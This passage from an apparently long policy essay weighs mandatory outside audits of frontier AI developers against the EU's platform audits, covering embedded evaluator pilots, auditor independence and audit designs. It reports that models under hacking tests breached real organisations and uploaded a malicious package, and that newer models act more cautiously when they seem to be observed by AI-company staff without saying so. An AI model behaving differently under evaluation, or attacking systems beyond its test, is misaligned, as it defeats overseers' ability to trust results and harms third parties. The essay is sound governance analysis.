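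| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second, broader assessment of monitoring is not final |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no fee; no published results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |
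| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire also publishes findings |

Transluce will have more access than outside evaluators have normally had. It will see the raw written reasoning of several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and many records of earlier training and test runs. An evaluator limited to the public product would see none of this.

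The evaluators' access is still well short of the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it is not comparable to an employee's. A critic in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to interview staff. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

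As thezvi points out, none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the most important omission for anyone interested in audits. The pilots are evaluations conducted inside the company, and they could find a serious fault in a model without establishing whether OpenAI had broken its own rules by using it. They are also not a consortium, because each organisation has its own scope and terms and none is responsible for an overall conclusion.

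Two of the terms could usefully become standard. First, Transluce will report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Second, Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is not a regulator, but this is better than giving the findings only to the managers whose work Transluce has examined.

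### Close enough to see, too close to criticise

Evaluators who spend months inside a company learn where to look for problems. They also get to know the people whose work they judge, rely on them for explanations and may hope to join them. OpenAI approves the Transluce team members who work there and provides their devices and workspace. Apollo Research has already worked with OpenAI on several studies. Such ties do not prove bias, but a reader of a favourable report cannot easily tell whether the evaluator found few problems or had become too sympathetic. Goodfire is the hardest case, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion.

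Waiting periods and rotation would help. A rule could, for example, bar evaluators from taking a job at the host company for a year and require part of the team to rotate out every six months. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions between the industry and its auditors. But a team that leaves after six weeks may have only just learned how the company's systems work, so it is better to replace individuals in turn than the whole team at once.

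Protecting trade secrets can make evaluators more dependent on the developers they evaluate. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to whole organisations, a small evaluator could have only one such client and would suffer badly if that client ended the arrangement. It would be safer to apply the rule to individual employees and keep the teams' information separate.

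The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. In its European Commission call of 27 November, it points to three existing proposals: a white paper by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance; Apollo Research's principles for embedded evaluations; and the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions, which it published with a public letter. It asks participants for their own proposals on questions such as:

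- Which logs, training data and incident records should evaluators see, and for how long?
- Who settles a dispute if they want to widen the scope of their work?
- On what grounds may a provider redact or delay a report?
- Should a regulator grade embedded evaluators?
- Does embedding call for waiting periods and rotation?

On most of these points, OpenAI's pilots leave the final say with OpenAI. METR said in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. The workshop cannot impose this, but the AI Office could use the answers when judging what "state of the art" requires in the Code.

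Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed a different solution, placing EU safety teams inside the developers. The developer would not choose these evaluators, but the AI Office would have trouble finding enough of them. Martino Lena also warns that access is only a first step. Developers still decide what "safe" means, which result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and she wants them to disclose these decisions in a common public format. An embedded evaluator who simply accepted those decisions would repeat the platform auditors' mistake of using the company's own benchmarks.

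### Who would inspect the auditors?

Evaluators can harm people outside the test. In 2026, models reached the systems of real companies during tests run with Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates models' hacking skills. According to the news agency Anadolu, Anthropic's models breached three organisations in badly configured tests, and one model uploaded a malicious package that ran on 15 systems. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) also lists attacks on government websites among the year's incidents.

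In a hacking test, the targets should be copies on a closed network. If the network stays connected to the internet, an agent told to break in can attack a real machine instead. Even an independent and skilled evaluator may leave that connection open. Before a test starts, the developer and the evaluator should agree who checks the network, who can stop the test, who warns any victims and who pays for any damage. A third party should verify that they have agreed on this.

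Financial auditing is the obvious comparison. American accountants largely supervised themselves until the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from the company. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The Act required the board to inspect audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least every three years.

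| | Auditors of listed US companies | Evaluators of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Firms must register with the board | No general requirement; the AI Office is developing scores, and California will register some auditors from 2029 |
| Inspection | The board opens the files of selected audits | No routine inspections |
| Punishment | Fines and bans | Mostly lost contracts and damaged reputations |
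| Who pays the inspector | Mainly a levy on listed companies | Nobody |

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, resembles the older system, in which the profession wrote and policed its own rules. It is a reasonable start for a young field, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. But relying on it for mandatory audits would be unwise. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. In California, Governor Newsom has asked a group of experts whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit and whether to require embedded evaluators at the developers of the most powerful systems.

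An inspector of AI auditors would need to ask different questions from an inspector of financial auditors. It could check whether the auditor disclosed its ties to the developer, secured its test environment, made a serious effort at elicitation and kept its prompts and results. It should punish carelessness, concealment and claims that go beyond the evidence, but be slower to punish a wrong conclusion. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show that honest, skilled evaluators can produce a result that nobody knows how to interpret. If evaluators faced large penalties whenever a model turned out to be more dangerous than they had thought, they would probably disclaim conclusions as often as the platform auditors do, or leave the field.

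In the EU, the AI Office is the natural candidate to inspect external evaluators, because it already receives their reports and is learning how to score the people who write them. But it may also want to hire the same few organisations for its own tests under Article 92, and would then have a reason to overlook their mistakes. Its inspectors should therefore work separately from the staff who commission tests, and publish what they find.

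## Which lessons from platform audits carry over to frontier models?

In March 2025, Soder and Oueslati called the DSA "a particularly powerful analogy" for general-purpose AI. The EU had required yearly outside audits of platforms even though the technology was sensitive and few organisations knew how to assess it, so they saw no reason to exempt AI models. Only the first round of audit reports was out then. Two rounds and the first reports of a third are now available, and a sceptic can use the same analogy to argue against requiring outside audits of AI models.

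### The argument against a mandate

The sceptic's argument has three premises:

1. Mandatory audits under the DSA mostly produced paperwork.
2. The causes would also be present at frontier developers.
3. Paperwork is worse than no audit, because it reassures people falsely or uses up scarce experts.

A sceptic could fairly call the audits of systemic risk "paperwork". The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the first round gave no new information on platforms' risks or on whether their countermeasures worked. Snap's risk assessment, for example, had seven pages on physical and mental well-being, but it dealt largely with harmful content and did not consider that Snapchat's Quick Add feature recommends adults to minors. Auditors did better on narrower duties, where they found wrong figures in published reports. Even the paperwork gives what Albert calls "some baseline of visibility", though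 he warns that checklists can entrench procedural measures at the expense of real accountability. But frontier developers' most important duties resemble the systemic risk duties, on which the audits were weakest, so the better results on narrower duties only partly answer the sceptic.

Whether the causes would recur depends partly on how legislators write the law. Vague duties almost certainly would recur, because developers set their own danger thresholds. Audited firms would choose their own auditors only if the law let them, as Illinois's does. The habits of accounting firms would matter less if specialist evaluators did the technical work. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure evaluation results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Platform auditors mostly avoided this problem because they tested so little.

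The weakest part of the argument is the claim that paperwork is worse than nothing. Suppose a reader sees a 20% chance that a developer's safeguards are seriously inadequate. If inadequate safeguards pass an audit 85% of the time and adequate ones pass 95% of the time, a pass should lower the reader's estimate only to about 18%. A reader who wrongly believes that the audit catches nine out of ten inadequate safeguards would lower it to under 3%. The false reassurance therefore comes from misreading the audit, and auditors can reduce it by stating clearly what they did not test.

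The Commission did not misread the audits in this way, and fined X even though X had cited an independent audit in its defence. Customers and insurers may be easier to mislead. A commentary in Fortune (2026) expresses hope that independent verification will make frontier AI risks insurable, but an insurer that relied on a poor audit could set its premiums far too low. Legal protection for audited companies would make matters worse, since a poor audit could then weaken victims' claims. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

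People also disagree about whether experts are scarce. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. According to the Fortune commentary, organisations such as METR, SecureBio and the large audit firms already have much of the relevant expertise, but there is no system that requires and rewards independent evaluation.

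An audit needs different people for different questions. A records specialist can check whether a test took place before a release, but it may take a virologist to see that it was the wrong test. A mandate wastes the virologist's time if it requires her to fill in a form that the records specialist could have completed. This is a reason to divide the work by expertise in both mandatory and voluntary evaluations.

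The sceptic's argument therefore tells against copying the DSA's audit system, but does not show that every mandate would be harmful.

### The argument for a mandate

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Voluntary checks depend on the developer's consent.
2. The DSA made platforms disclose their benchmarks and let a strict auditor publish its findings.
3. Legislators can mend the faults in the DSA's design.

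The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack supports the point about consent. The three outside researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). According to Reuters, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

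METR and Redwood Research praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. So the need for the developer's consent can affect a report even when the developer cooperates and the evaluators stand by their conclusions.

The developer's consent matters somewhat less in the EU because of the Code of Practice and the AI Office's own powers, but neither provides for regular audits of the developer. Even a mandatory audit would depend on the developer's consent if the developer could choose the auditor and negotiate the questions.

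The DSA has a good record on disclosure, but it would be hard to repeat with frontier models. X could not stop the publication of FTI's criticism, and outsiders learned how many infringements Facebook tolerates before it suspends a user. Frontier developers already publish their safety frameworks, so an audit that disclosed only the thresholds in them would add little. Outsiders know much less about how hard a developer tried to elicit dangerous capabilities, which unfavourable results it left out, and what it does with models it has not released. A law would have to require auditors to report on these subjects.

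Legislators can fix flaws in an audit system, but they may take a long time. Gujarat began requiring audits of polluting plants in 1996 but introduced random assignment of auditors and back-checks only in 2015. The Commission's rules for platform audits had not changed by August 2026, more than a year and a half after the first reports appeared. Safeguards are easier to write into a new law than to add after companies and auditors have adapted to working without them.

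New laws can also remove safeguards. Under a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and its models, and would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation, which could include Illinois's audit duty. Whether that would strengthen or weaken outside checks depends on unsettled details, such as who chooses the evaluator.

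The argument for a mandate therefore holds only if the law avoids the DSA's main faults from the start. This is consistent with the sceptic's objection to copying the DSA.

### Where platforms and models differ

Both arguments assume that platforms and models are similar enough to compare. Some differences make an auditor's work easier at an AI developer than at a platform, but most make it harder.

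| | Large platforms | Frontier models | Effect on the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Live, personalised services that are hard to copy | The same model can repeat a task thousands of times | Easier, unless the model behaves differently when tested |
| Harm | Much of it already occurs and leaves records | The worst harms are rare or have never occurred | Harder |
| Number of firms | 25 services needed a second-round audit | Probably 5 to 15 providers under the Code's safety chapter | Easier to cover them all, harder to stay independent |
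| Pace of change | Frequent changes, but the basic service lasts for years | New models every few months | Harder |
| Secrets | Business and security information, users' data | Also model weights and dangerous knowledge | Harder |
| Criteria | Vague on systemic risk | Mostly the developer's own thresholds | About the same |

Model evaluators' biggest advantage over platform auditors is that they can test the system directly. A platform auditor who wants to know what a teenager sees has to create accounts and use them for weeks. An evaluator can give a model 1,000 tasks overnight, change one safeguard and repeat them the next day. Choosing auditors who mainly read documents would therefore be much harder to defend for models than for platforms.

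How much access such tests need depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied the auditors' access to the audited model's internal computations, number of queries and computing power.

- **Measuring bias.** The auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access.
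- **Detecting manipulation.** The auditor had to notice when a developer passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Access to the internal computations was decisive.
- **Detecting lies.** The auditor had to recognise false replies from four large language models. Access to a single internal layer brought most of the benefit. More queries and computing power helped modestly.

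An auditor who can use only the public interface may therefore measure bias well and still miss a developer that cheats. The first two tasks used small classifiers trained for the study, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models. But the results suggest that a law should base an auditor's access on the purpose of the audit instead of giving every auditor the same access.

Direct testing is also less reliable if models can tell who is testing them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by Transluce in which researchers gave models the same tasks and changed only who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer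 models no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor probably needs samples to see what a model does in ordinary use and deliberate tests to find out what else it might do.

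Sampling also rarely catches the worst harms. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million, an auditor who samples 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 such cases daily. Platform auditors can look for illegal posts among those that users have reported, but nobody has a comparable file of AI-assisted biological attacks. Auditors of AI models therefore have to rely more on proxies and on checks of safeguards.

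The DSA's audit timetable would be almost useless for judging individual frontier models, because developers release new ones so often. BDO's audit of X covered a period that began in August 2024, and the report appeared in late November 2025, about 15 months later. On the same schedule, a report on a frontier developer could describe several models that the company had already replaced. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly argues that certification at a single point in time fails for systems that change between measurements.

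Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when these no longer hold. Auditors would periodically review subjects that change slowly, such as who can stop a release. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra checks, and software would monitor settings that change daily. This would suit frontier developers much better than one yearly report, but it would also cost more and give auditors less time to exchange information with each other.

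Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to conducting an audit than to publishing it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. It is harder to settle who decides what the public may read. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Sending the full report to the regulator, as the DSA requires, at least lets someone outside the company check whether the redactions are reasonable.

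Platform audits and AI evaluations both lack settled criteria. Platform auditors have no agreed limit for known harms, such as how much illegal content is too much. AI evaluators have the same problem, and often lack reliable measurements too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and reports little agreement about the key risks. Guidance on acceptable risk would therefore help an AI auditor less than the Commission's guidelines on minors help a platform auditor.

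### Mandate now, or wait for better science?

Advocates of an early mandate expect the missing standards and auditors to emerge as audits are carried out. Soder and Oueslati wanted to draw new evaluation organisations into the market through assured demand, along with grants and competitions from the AI Office and EU countries. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the US government to secure access to frontier developers for outside evaluators, so that these evaluators can investigate incidents and oversee safety practices.

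Some developers have moved towards supporting mandatory external evaluation. In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder. On 30 November he added evaluators with "employee-like access" to his outline for a law, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would require third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

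These companies may have changed their view because of the year's incidents. They may also prefer one mild national law to several strict state laws. A paper co-written by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside assessment could create "regulatory moats" that protect established companies from competitors. It also notes that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

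Those who argue for waiting are more often cautious about outside assessment than hostile to it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, wrote that outside assessment can bring valuable expertise "in appropriate contexts". It wanted evaluation science and best practice to develop alongside longer-term standards. This approach would let developers decide case by case, which a mandate would largely prevent. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation with no commercial interest in delay, has a related concern. According to Computer Weekly, it warned that if the skills required of auditors are defined too narrowly or rigidly, they may not cover all the risks or keep up with the technology.

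*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, and acting too late can leave society exposed. The report favours California's SB 53, which lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies a role in verifying it. That evidence can then inform later laws.

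Requiring audits early can cause problems, as the DSA shows. Auditors started before the Commission had explained what it expected on systemic risk, and they used different definitions for the same duty. One common rule did emerge through practice, but the large accounting firms wrote it, and it required auditors to avoid conclusions during investigations. Standards can develop through practice, but auditors may shape them to suit themselves if the regulator gives no guidance.

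Waiting for better methods before mandating evaluation has a similar problem, because evaluators need access to frontier models to improve those methods, and without a mandate the developers decide who gets it. A mandate may therefore help improve the methods by providing that access. The methods are also unlikely ever to be finished, because each new generation of models can require different tests.

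The two sides are partly arguing about different duties. A law can require access, record-keeping and reports to the regulator now, since none of these depends on knowing how much risk is acceptable. It would be unwise to introduce pass marks, safety certificates or legal protection for audited companies at the same time. California has taken a different order, regulating auditors without requiring developers to hire them. That could improve the supply of auditors without guaranteeing them work.

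### Three designs against the DSA's failures

A legislator could copy the DSA's yearly audit, limit the mandate to checking specific claims, or have a regulator assign the auditors and recheck their work. The table compares how these designs would handle the main failures of the platform audits, assuming that the developer chooses the auditor in the first two.

| Failure under the DSA | Yearly audit on the DSA model | Check of specific claims | Assigned auditors with back-checks |
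|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors judge procedure instead of results | Would probably recur | Less of a problem if the claims concern results | Less likely, but vague duties would still be hard to judge |
| Auditors borrow the company's criteria | Would recur | Would recur unless the law lists the claims | The regulator could set criteria when it assigns the work |
| Auditors do little hands-on testing | Would probably recur | Depends on the claim | Back-checks could expose missing tests |
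| Auditors withhold conclusions during investigations | Would probably recur | Could recur | The regulator could share evidence or insist on a conclusion |
| The company replaces a strict auditor | Would recur | Would recur | The company could not do this |
| Findings arrive late | Worse than for platforms | The auditor could check the claims at each release | Depends on the timetable |

Suppose a developer says that it tested a new model's hacking skills before any of its staff used the model for ordinary work. A DSA-style auditor might confirm, many months later, that the company had a policy requiring such tests. An auditor checking the specific claim would compare the date of the test with records of the model's first internal use. An assigned auditor could also repeat some of the hacking tasks, and the regulator could repeat a few of the auditor's tests.

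The yearly audit covers the widest range of duties and makes a company explain itself regularly. It could work reasonably well for matters that change slowly, such as staff training, incident procedures and protection for whistleblowers. It is a poor way to judge a particular model, and a developer could replace a critical auditor, as X did.

**Checks of specific claims** build on what platform auditors did best. They also make it easier to protect confidential information, because an auditor can often publish whether a claim is true without releasing the underlying records. But a developer that faces consequences for false claims has a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones, so the law would need to list the claims that every large developer must make, for example that outsiders tested the version on sale or that its safeguards run wherever people can use the model.

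Someone then has to write that list. Hadfield and Clark (2026) point out in *Regulatory Markets* that legislators struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements, while leaving the standards to industry lets private companies make choices that belong to the public. Legislators could decide which questions a developer must answer and leave the methods of checking to a technical body that can revise them. Precise claims would still not guarantee careful audits. For example, FTI gave X a favourable grade on a deadline that X had missed, and no inspector corrected it.

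**Assigned auditors with back-checks** address that problem and the loss of a strict auditor. They also weaken the threat that evaluators will lose future access if they write a critical report, because access would no longer depend on the developer's invitation. Bak-Coleman thinks evaluators' own rules cannot remove this threat. Assignment could also help during investigations, because a regulator could confidentially show an auditor it had appointed the evidence that accounting firms say they lack.

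This design depends heavily on the regulator, and the AI Office's safety team is small. The law would also need waiting periods, since a developer could still offer an evaluator's staff well-paid jobs.

None of the three designs makes a developer act on what the auditor finds. Bogen has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Hatheway likewise argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Department of Commerce could act to stop a model. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Many failures that an auditor might find, such as a skipped test or a faulty filter, would fall far below that threshold. In the EU, the AI Office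 can order corrections and impose fines for breaches of the AI Act without showing a risk of that size.

A legislator could also combine the designs by having an assigned auditor check a fixed list of claims at each major release and review the developer's procedures once a year. The claims would give the auditor something definite to test, and assignment would prevent the developer from choosing a more lenient auditor. This would need more staff than the AI Office has today, so it would have to start with a few developers and a short list of claims.
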